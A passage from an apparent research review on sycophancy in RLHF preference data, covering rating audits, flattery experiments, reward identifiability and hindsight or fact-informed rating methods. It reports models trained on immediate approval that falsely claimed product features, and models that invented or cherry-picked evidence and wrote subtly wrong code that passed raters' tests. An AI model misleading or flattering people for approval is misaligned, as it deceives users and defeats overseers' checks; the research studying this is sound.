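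Community Alignment's annotators in the United States also leaned towards agreement on factual claims, with a gap of +10.1 for invalid claims and +3.4 for valid ones. They leaned away from agreement on contested claims that users made about themselves, where the gap was −14.2.

Figures from small slices are also uncertain, and the researchers report any slice with more than 100 comparisons. If half the comparisons were ties, the margin of error would be about ±14 points with 100 comparisons and ±4 with 1,000. Community Alignment's −2.3 may therefore reflect no preference, whereas Chatbot Arena's +23.4 is too large to dismiss as this kind of noise.

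The gap also varied with what users seemed to want. In Chatbot Arena, it was +21.8 when users were right but defensive or plainly looking for validation, and +13.4 when they were right and invited criticism. When they were wrong and invited criticism, it was −3.5. High stakes did not reliably make raters more careful. From low to high stakes, the gap fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena.

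For replies that the grader flags for inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrink to +2.3 in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. They are small largely because the grader usually gives both replies in a pair the same verdict. In the pairs where only one reply agreed inappropriately, raters chose that reply 58%, 55% and 50% of the time respectively. Even 50% is poor, since a rater who reliably noticed and disliked inappropriate agreement would choose such replies much less often.

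Raters also dislike being contradicted when they are right. When only one of two replies pushed back inappropriately, Chatbot Arena voters rejected it 74% of the time and HH-RLHF crowdworkers rejected it 59% of the time. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable objection to bad corrections, and a reward model should keep that part.

Two other language models regraded many of the same pairs and found gaps in the same direction in all three datasets. But when judging which reply was more agreeable, or whether the two tied, any two graders gave the same answer on only 54% to 61% of pairs. Grading errors partly cancel out across thousands of pairs, so the overall gaps are more reliable than the labels on individual replies or the figures for the smallest subsets.

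Sharma and colleagues (2023) and Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) can both be right. Both found that raters in HH-RLHF lean towards agreement. Sharma and colleagues used a regression to rank agreement against other features, and a feature can rank near the top while changing the odds by only a few points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined when raters prefer agreement, and found that in HH-RLHF they often do so when the user's claim is valid. A reward model trained on such ratings could still learn to favour agreement regardless of whether the claim is valid, particularly if valid claims are common in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model to test it.

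### Tone on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena turns its votes into a ranking of models, so a liking for cheerfulness could put a model higher than its answers deserve. In an analysis of its own votes, Chatbot Arena tried to remove that advantage. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive, following instructions to ignore the user's messages. A logistic regression then estimated the strength of each model alongside the effects of tone, emojis, formatting and length. In simplified form, for models $A$ and $B$:

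$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)\big)$$

The vectors $z_A$ and $z_B$ describe the style of the two replies, $\gamma$ measures how much voters like each element of style, and $\theta$ is each model's strength after accounting for style. The leaderboard can then rank the models by $\theta$. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style, rose.

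In the raw votes, a very positive tone beat a neutral one 64% of the time and a negative one 78% of the time. A very negative tone also beat a neutral one 54% of the time, which the analysis attributes to requests such as "Roast me". Neutral replies lost to every tone except mildly negative, so part of the preference may be for liveliness rather than positivity.

Tone is also an imperfect proxy for approval, because the classifier would rate a cheerful correction of the candle plan as more positive than a flatly worded endorsement of it.

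According to the analysis, better answers may also tend to sound more positive. If so, the 64% partly reflects quality, and the adjustment could remove credit that a good model had earned. A positive tone still had a strong effect in a second version of the regression, which kept tone and emojis but dropped the formatting features. However, without those features, the estimated effect of tone can include the effect of any formatting that tends to accompany it, which weakens this evidence.

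### Whether people prefer flattery

Every audit of existing ratings faces this difficulty, because nobody assigned the flattery at random. Two groups of researchers have run experiments that do assign it at random, and their results seem to conflict.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dilemma, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's conduct. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their conduct.

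Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, affirmation also raised their intention to return by 13% and their trust in the AI's competence and integrity by 6% to 9%. Participants who received affirming replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Many described the affirming chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they apparently mistook its agreement for an impartial judgement.

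One experiment also varied the style of the replies, which were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Warmth had no significant effect on participants' ratings of quality or their intention to return. This fits poorly with Chatbot Arena's results on tone, and suggests that in personal conflicts, taking the user's side matters more than sounding friendly.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no preference for extra flattery. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then chatted with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in that leaning. Of the ordinary chatbot's arguments, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and the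 instruction increased this to 77%.

After each chat, participants rated how useful and how enjoyable it had been. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, knowing that the researchers would honour the choice for a random 1% of them. The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment, and participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last result is only weakly significant. The same measures can detect larger differences, since participants rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again.

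| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Personal conflicts | Economic and social decisions, many with money at stake |
| Less sycophantic option | Criticises the user's conduct | Behaves like an ordinary chatbot |
| More sycophantic option | Affirms the user's conduct | Builds confidence in the user's leaning |
| What each participant sees | One option | Both options, on different tasks |
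| Measures | Quality, trust, intention to return | Usefulness, enjoyment, choice of chatbot for a later task |
| Result | Preference for the more sycophantic option | Slight preference for the less sycophantic option |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared different levels of flattery. The affirming chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their ordinary chatbot with 102 other models and found it about as sycophantic as the average. So the more flattering chatbot in the first experiment was roughly similar to the less flattering one in the second. People may prefer today's usual level of support to criticism without wanting more support than that. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users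 like best. However, the two studies measured sycophancy differently, and nobody has yet tested the whole range of flattery on a single task.

The subject probably affects ratings too. Someone estimating a tax bill for a bonus has a reason to want the right number, while someone describing a quarrel may have more to gain, in the short run, from hearing that they behaved well. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral option because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Their result could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for praise.

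*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 participants discussed relationships and everyday habits with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Participants generally preferred to take advice from friends and family, but the sycophantic chatbot narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. The effect was small, but it appeared early and lasted throughout. Feeling understood by the chatbot explained more of the effect than any other factor measured, while greater certainty did not explain it.

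A slight preference for the less sycophantic chatbot may be weak evidence that people notice what they lose to flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. The more sycophantic chatbot barely changed the gap between decisions, yet its usefulness rating was only 0.07 points lower. Participants gave their ratings straight after deciding.

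Researchers at Bocconi University, Stanford University and Sciences Po have registered a trial, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, in which participants answer 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics and political misperceptions. For 30 of the questions, they see an AI's response, estimate the chance that it is correct and give it up to five stars. The researchers vary when participants learn the correct answers, so the trial could show how much of a flattering answer's appeal depends on the rater not knowing that it is wrong. The registry entry lists a start date of May 2026 and gives no results yet.

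## What ratings alone cannot reveal, and what must be added

Audits can show that approving replies win more often than other replies, and experiments can show that affirmation raises ratings. Neither shows whether raters would still prefer those replies after thinking about it, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not settle the question.

### Two worlds with the same ratings

Suppose both replies to the candle plan now point out the £3 loss and explain how to fix it. The only difference is that one also contains a few warm sentences about the branding.

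In the first world, raters value encouragement and, after weighing the two replies, would consider the warmer one better by 0.4 score units. In the second, they would consider the replies equally good after weighing them, but a reflexive response to pleasant text adds 0.4 to the warmer reply's score when they choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.4 gives the warmer reply a 60% win rate in both worlds. A million more ratings would make that figure more precise but would not make the two worlds easier to tell apart.

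Let $v$ be the value raters place on encouragement and $b$ the boost from the reflex. The win rate depends only on the sum $v + b$, so $v = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$ fit the ratings as well as attributing the whole 0.4 to either one.

Now suppose the raters choose again, this time free of the reflex. The warmer reply still wins 60% of the time in the first world, but only 50% in the second. This works only if the second rating really is free of the reflex. If a share $\lambda$ of it survives, the second rating measures $v + \lambda b$. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the score differences that the two rounds imply, the value is

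$$v = \frac{s_2 - \lambda s_1}{1 - \lambda}$$

Say the second win rate is 55%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.2. If none of the reflex survived, $v$ is 0.2 and half of the liking was considered. If half of the reflex survived, $v$ is 0 and none of the liking was considered. We can't determine $\lambda$ from the win rates, and if the whole reflex survived ($\lambda = 1$), the second round adds no information. The second rating can also understate $v$, because raters who have just read a warning about flattery might mark down encouragement they sincerely value, which would make the first world look like the second.

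### What a preference pair fixes

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the replies a rater sees like a medical treatment and the rater's choice like its outcome. They show that the difference between two replies' scores is identifiable under three assumptions:

- The recorded choice is the one the rater would make when shown that pair.
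- Nothing unrecorded affects both which prompts and replies a rater sees and which replies they prefer.
- Every combination of prompt and replies has some chance of appearing.

The win rate then determines the difference between two replies' scores, but any constant can still be added to all the scores for a given prompt. Adding 3 to the score of every reply about the candle plan and subtracting 7 from the score of every reply about a tax bill would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. So a score of 1.4 on one prompt and 1.0 on another doesn't show that the first reply is better.

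For training the policy, this shift is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general test: ambiguity matters only if rewards that fit the data equally well lead to different results when someone uses them. Under the training objective with a drift penalty, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

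$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

A shift multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every reply to a prompt, so the probabilities stay the same.

The two worlds fail that test. Suppose the starting model writes the warmer and the plainer reply equally often, and $\beta$ is 5. Rewarding the full difference of 0.4 makes the warmer reply about 7.4 times as likely as the plainer one, so it appears 88% of the time. That increase reflects what raters value in the first world, but in the second the warmer reply should have stayed at 50%.

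Real datasets may also fail to meet the assumptions. When people write their own prompts, as on Chatbot Arena, the same trait can affect both what they ask and which reply they prefer. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive replies full of jargon and also like jargon more than other users do. Similarly, people who paste in work they are proud of may be unusually fond of praise, and a reward model trained on their choices could overestimate how much other users like it. If two features, such as encouragement and length, always occur together, no analysis of the ratings can separate their effects.

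Even an analysis that isolated encouragement perfectly would recover only the 0.4. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) say that splitting one feature into a legitimate and a spurious part requires more than ratings, and they list deliberate interventions, verified labels, and the assumption that relationships stay stable across datasets.

### Values and errors

The problem is older than reward models for chatbots. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could work out what people want from what they do, given that people make mistakes. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents the person's values, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour, including every bias and lapse. To give the observer the best possible chance, they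 assume the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows how the person would act in every situation.

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any set of values. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, since the theorem holds even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

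A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. In any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, three absurd explanations come close to the shortest possible:

- The person has no values and simply behaves this way.
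- The person wants exactly what they do, at every moment, and never errs.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do and always fails to get it.

They also prove that reversing both the values and the planner in any explanation produces another explanation of similar length. A sensible account of someone's values is therefore about as simple as one with the opposite values and a planner that always aims at the worst result. If a rater keeps choosing the warmer reply, the rater may like warmth, or may hate it and reliably choose what they hate. Both accounts fit the ratings, and we reject the second because of what we assume about people.

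The last step of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture, which is weaker than their proofs. They argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of each bias and because people disagree about what is rational. But a reasonable explanation can be long and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, which is complicated. One could also invent absurd explanations in physics, such as a law that merely lists everything that happens, and few physicists would give up on simplicity because of them. Even if the conjecture is wrong, though, simplicity gives little help in choosing between an explanation and its reverse.

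Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring people's values from their behaviour requires "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which values are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand, Bob bets as if his is stronger, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same call. Watching how Alice plays when she can see Bob's cards would help to distinguish them, provided we assume that she acts sensibly on what she sees. Showing a rater the candle plan's cost table relies on the same assumption about the rater.

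### Averaging over unrecorded motives

The two-worlds example gave every rater the same motive. In practice, one rater may be hurried, another flattered and a third checking the sums, and the dataset doesn't record these differences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the rating but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions.

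They write the value of reply $a$ in context $z$ as $u(a,z)$ and assume that the rater picks the reply with the higher $u$. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the learned scores again rank replies by Borda count, but here the "voters" can be one person's changing motives.

The learned ranking can differ from the ranking by average worth. In the original example, one reply calls the candle plan ready to launch and the other offers a correction. Suppose that raters are hurried 60% of the time and then find the approving reply better by 1 unit, while attentive raters find the correcting reply better by 5. The correcting reply is better by 1.4 units on average, but the approving reply wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.4 higher.

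If the attentive raters' preference falls from 5 units to 1.2, the approving reply becomes better on average, by 0.12, but every comparison comes out as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method of turning comparisons into scores can always recover the ranking by average worth, even with unlimited comparisons.

They also prove that the learned ranking matches the average if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every reply, and the noise difference between two replies is equally likely to favour either one and can be arbitrarily small. Ordinary carelessness might roughly satisfy these conditions, but a liking for praise doesn't, because it raises the ratings only of replies that contain praise.

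Even an accurate average of ratings across contexts would be the wrong target for this problem, because it combines what raters feel when hurried with what they conclude when paying attention. Someone still has to decide which contexts should count.

Disagreement among raters can at least show that hidden context exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of scores for each reply, then measured how much of the variation the replies explained. In one version, the share was 0.89 for HH-RLHF's helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for its harmlessness ratings, but 0.53 when they mixed the two without labelling which was which. But this method couldn't separate the two worlds, because their ratings, and therefore their disagreement, are identical. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that working conditions could shift many raters in the same direction,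 a bias that averaging independent ratings would not remove.

### A user in two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model online browsing as a conflict between impulse and reflection. An impulsive "system 1" keeps browsing whenever an item appeals to it. Otherwise, a reflective "system 2" decides whether to stay, taking into account that system 1 may take over again later. They treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, and assume that the platform aims to satisfy them but observes only how long people stay.

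Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average to system 2 while its interest lasts, and costs $W$ in time that the person could have spent elsewhere. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability $q$, and system 1 takes control with probability $p$. If the person visits at all, the expected number of items $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

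Take $\bar v = 3$ and $W = 1$, and suppose that the platform tries two changes to its content:

| | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More lasting interest | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| More impulsive appeal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |

Both changes lengthen the visit from two items to three, but one makes the person better off and the other worse off. The platform can't tell which has happened from behaviour during the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys and records of whether people come back, though a survey helps only if its answers reflect system 2.

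The model concerns repeated browsing, so it applies to a single choice between two replies only by analogy. It is still useful for showing why not all impulse should be treated as harm. When impulsive appeal and lasting value rise together, the best content for the person can have some of both. Encouragement that keeps the user reading until they reach the £3 could be an example.

### Information that could separate the two worlds

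Each model needs something from outside the ratings. Five kinds of extra information are available in principle, and each comes with an assumption of its own:

| Added information | Use in the two-worlds example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Truth label | None, as both replies are accurate; it can expose unearned agreement | The label is correct and covers the claims that matter |
| Changed instruction, asking which reply the rater would stand by | Gives 60% in the first world and 50% in the second | It removes the reflex and leaves sincere liking intact |
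| Delayed outcome, with a new rating once the results are in | May separate them | The result reflects the reply rather than luck, and hindsight adds no bias |
| Edited reply, with and without the encouragement | Shows that encouragement causes the 0.4, which is true in both worlds | The edit changes nothing else |
| Rater with no stake | Gives 60% in the first world and 50% in the second | The outsider lacks the reflex but values encouragement as much as the user does |

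The wording of a changed instruction matters a great deal, because if it tells raters to ignore encouragement and they obey, the win rate falls to 50% whether they had simply liked the praise or had judged that it made the response better. An outsider's ratings can mislead in a similar way, because praise addressed to someone else may not affect the outsider even when the user has good reason to value it. Agreement between two methods is more convincing than a result from one, but only if the methods are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

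An AI judge can also supply the missing assumption. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) assume that a true preference lies beneath a biased choice. A language model estimates the chance that each choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the training gives suspect choices less weight. They tested this on questions with a known better answer, such as problems that invite the gambler's fallacy, and used some of those answers to tune the method. There are no such known answers for encouragement. A judge that treated encouragement as a bias would discount votes for the warmer reply in both worlds.

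Asking people to rate the same thing again doesn't help much. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings. In 136 of 683 pairs, or about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Repetition can expose inconsistent ratings like these, but it would miss a reflex that works every time, because the scores would be consistent.

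Their findings also raise the possibility that people build some preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, there is no settled $v$ to recover for those preferences, and the second rating would partly create the judgement it is meant to reveal. A developer could still prefer a judgement formed with the cost table in view, but would have to defend that choice on its merits.

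### Whether enjoying encouragement is an error

Some people would reject the description of the second world and count the 0.4 as part of a reply's quality in both worlds. They could say that enjoyment is real and, unlike the belief that a plan is ready to launch, can't be false. People seek out encouraging teachers and friends, they could argue, and a developer who discounts that pleasure replaces the user's values with their own. They could also doubt that reflection is a better guide, since raters who think again may just give the answer that sounds more serious. Kleinberg and colleagues favour system 2 by assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" can have a genuine preference, even if it isn't the one the developer meant to measure.

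This is a good argument against treating every liking for encouragement as contamination. In the first world, removing the 0.4 would make the policy worse by the raters' own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to the developer, who can't establish from ratings alone that the liking is an error.

But a person can enjoy something without wanting that enjoyment to decide their choice. Raters in the second world enjoy the warm sentences but would give that enjoyment no weight when choosing between two pieces of business advice. So the fact that raters enjoy the warm sentences doesn't show which world we are in.

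The argument is even weaker for unearned approval. The candle seller enjoys hearing "ready to launch" largely because they believe it, and would probably stop enjoying it after seeing the cost table. They might still enjoy praise for the branding. Asking whether the rater still likes a sentence once they know the facts distinguishes many such cases, though some people would knowingly choose a comforting falsehood.

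It also matters whose enjoyment the rating records. A contractor's enjoyment of a reply is poor evidence that the user would enjoy it, and a reply the user enjoys may harm other people. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict, and the other person in the conflict did not get to rate the replies.

A developer can count enjoyment as part of quality and still score it separately from accuracy. In *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, an untested proposal, Parris (2026) recommends scoring different kinds of dissatisfaction separately, so that a falsehood and an interruption to the conversation don't look alike. Separate scores for enjoyment and accuracy would let the developer reward kindness without treating it as evidence that the plan works. The developer would still have to decide how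 much enjoyment could make up for a missed £3.

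## Collecting ratings that reflect considered judgement

A developer who wants considered ratings can change who rates the replies, when they do it, and what information and questions they get. The evidence is much better for some of these changes than for others.

### Authors and outsiders as raters

Either the candle seller or a paid contractor could rate the two replies to the candle plan. Shapira and colleagues' author-coupling conjecture is that ratings from people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than ratings from outsiders. A reply that agrees with a user's mistake looks true to the user who wrote the prompt, but it looks true to an outsider only if they share the mistake.

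Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and nobody seems to have published a direct test since. Existing datasets differ in whether authors did the rating, but they also differ in many other ways. For example, Cheng and colleagues studied people who imagined a conflict and people who described their own, but the first group read one reply while the second held a conversation, so comparing the groups wouldn't isolate the effect of authorship.

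A direct test would have three people rate the same pairs of replies. Participants write prompts that contain a checkable belief, and each prompt gets one reply that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it. The raters are the prompt's writer, an outsider who said beforehand that they hold the same belief, and an outsider who doesn't hold it. Suppose that when the belief is false, the writer chooses the agreeing reply 65% of the time, the like-minded outsider 60% and the other outsider 45%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the two outsiders' preferences differ by 0.61, which is the effect of sharing the mistake. The writer and the like-minded outsider differ by only 0.21, which is the effect of having written the prompt, perhaps through pride. Prompts with true beliefs would show whether outsiders also reject agreement when the user is right.

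The experiment would need about 1,500 independent comparisons per group to reliably detect a difference between 60% and 55%. The conjecture also covers trained models, so the researchers would also have to train one reward model on authors' ratings and another on outsiders', then compare the replies each one selects.

Outsiders have a disadvantage too, because they know less about what the user wanted. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), pairs of human judges agreed on 94% of comparisons for ordinary prompts but only 40% for prompts tailored to a particular user. The tailored set was small and the margin of error wide, but judges also reported having to imagine the view of someone whose preferences they might not share. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in a post with the writer's own, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45. A contractor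 can check the £3 loss as well as anyone, but may be a poor judge of whether the seller would find the correction kind or crushing. It could make sense to ask outsiders about accuracy and users about tone.

### Rating after the outcome

The candle seller would probably rate "ready to launch" differently after a month of losses. But waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people act on bad advice to obtain a rating is hard to justify. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the outcome instead in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

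Their argument starts from what a rater has to predict. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the chat, $s$ the state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit the user can expect from acting on what they now believe. An immediate rating estimates

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

where $b(z)$ is the user's own belief about the world. The reply can change that belief, so the policy can earn a higher rating by making the user too optimistic. A hindsight rating replaces $b(z)$ with the forecast $P_W$ of a separate "world model", which doesn't see the chat:

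$$V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

The reply can still affect what the user does, but it can no longer affect the forecast of what happens next.

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot sees a table of three products with their prices and features. The customer sees only part of the table and has a requirement, such as an 8K television. The customer asks questions, then buys one product or none. The customer's benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so overpaying reduces the benefit.

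A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was better. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. In one version the judge chose straight after the conversation, and in the other it first learned something about how the purchase had turned out. These are the shopping results for Llama 2 7B, trained by reinforcement learning:

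| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Customers were almost perfectly satisfied but usually worse off than if they had bought nothing. Training on hindsight feedback reversed this, even when the much smaller chatbot model simulated the outcomes.

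Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on Llama 3 8B, using ten scenarios. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
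| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, although one misled people far more often. After people learned one fact about the purchase, they rated that chatbot more than a point lower. This is good evidence that customers can be satisfied at first with bad advice, at least when they can't check the claims themselves.

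This study is weaker evidence about flattery, because its chatbots misstated product features and it didn't measure praise. On a separate test of how far answers shift with a user's stated preferences, training with hindsight feedback lowered the score slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667, while training with immediate feedback raised it slightly, to 0.700. A language model gave all the feedback used in training, so the human study shows that people preferred the resulting chatbot in hindsight, but not that training on people's own hindsight ratings would have worked as well.

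A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, whereas a business can fail for many reasons. Liang and colleagues accept that one simple simulation may not capture longer chains of events. They also prove a limit on the error from stopping a simulation after $N$ steps. If each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the benefit per step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most

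$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a range of 1, this is 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 40. A simulation of the candle business that ended on launch day would show orders coming in at £20 but not the bills for materials.

The bound also assumes that the simulated events are accurate. The policy can't make the world model more optimistic, but it can steer users towards actions that the world model already overrates. If the world model tends to predict that small businesses will succeed, ratings given in hindsight will also reward the answer "ready to launch". These ratings can also miss excessive caution. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they never found out whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

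Asking raters to judge again after a delay, without giving them new information, is cheaper but less useful. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same reply 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". Recording the strength of a preference therefore helps identify unstable ratings, though a strong preference can still be reflexive.

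### Giving raters the facts

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training could raise raters' approval without making answers more correct. In one task, a model answered a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and argued for its answer. Raters had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the story. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it.

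| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write programs that passed the raters' simple tests but contained mistakes.

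Later work undermines much of this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it couldn't recognise a correct answer. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and had little to learn except how to sound persuasive.

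They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested this only with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and did not repeat the human ratings. When they used the new policy model with the old, shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but perhaps not all of the original effect. They still consider the underlying risk plausible, and raters in the original study did make mistakes, even if standard training would produce fewer such misleading answers.

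A rater who sees only "the plan is ready to launch" and "the plan loses £3 a box" can judge which reply sounds more convincing, but needs the cost table to judge which is true. A reference answer can state the £3 loss outright, but somebody has to calculate it correctly first. If the reference answer also omits postage, it will wrongly support the approving reply. The reward model needs the cost table as well, or it may learn from well-informed ratings that negative replies tend to get higher ratings.

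More time should help raters who have something to check. Wen and colleagues took their reference answers for the stories from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so they treated unhurried reading as the standard. But time alone may do little. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who chatted for longer did not move further from their initial leanings, but people whose chats contained more objective facts did. These are correlations, because the experiment did not randomly assign the length of the chats or the number of facts.

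A critique of the reply, written by a person or another model, can direct a hurried rater to the right line of the cost table. In Sharma and colleagues' study, crowdworkers tended to prefer corrections that came with an explanation, which suggests that such help could work. But a critique can also persuade raters of something false, as invented evidence did in the story task. Critiques are safer if each criticism gives the rater something to check, such as "add materials and postage". Developers could also include some false criticisms to test whether raters check them.

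### Asking about correctness and tone separately

Separate scores for correctness and tone help only if raters keep the two apart when answering, and they don't necessarily do so.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, that version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. But participants rated it lower than the ordinary version on five-point scales for respect (by 0.78), satisfaction (by 0.64) and trust (by 0.52).

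Trust fell along with the other two ratings rather than following accuracy. This could be a halo effect, in which one impression influences every answer, but participants were also discussing matters of opinion and had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy. None of the three scales was about whether the replies were correct. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so participants may have disliked the blunt tone rather than the disagreement. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

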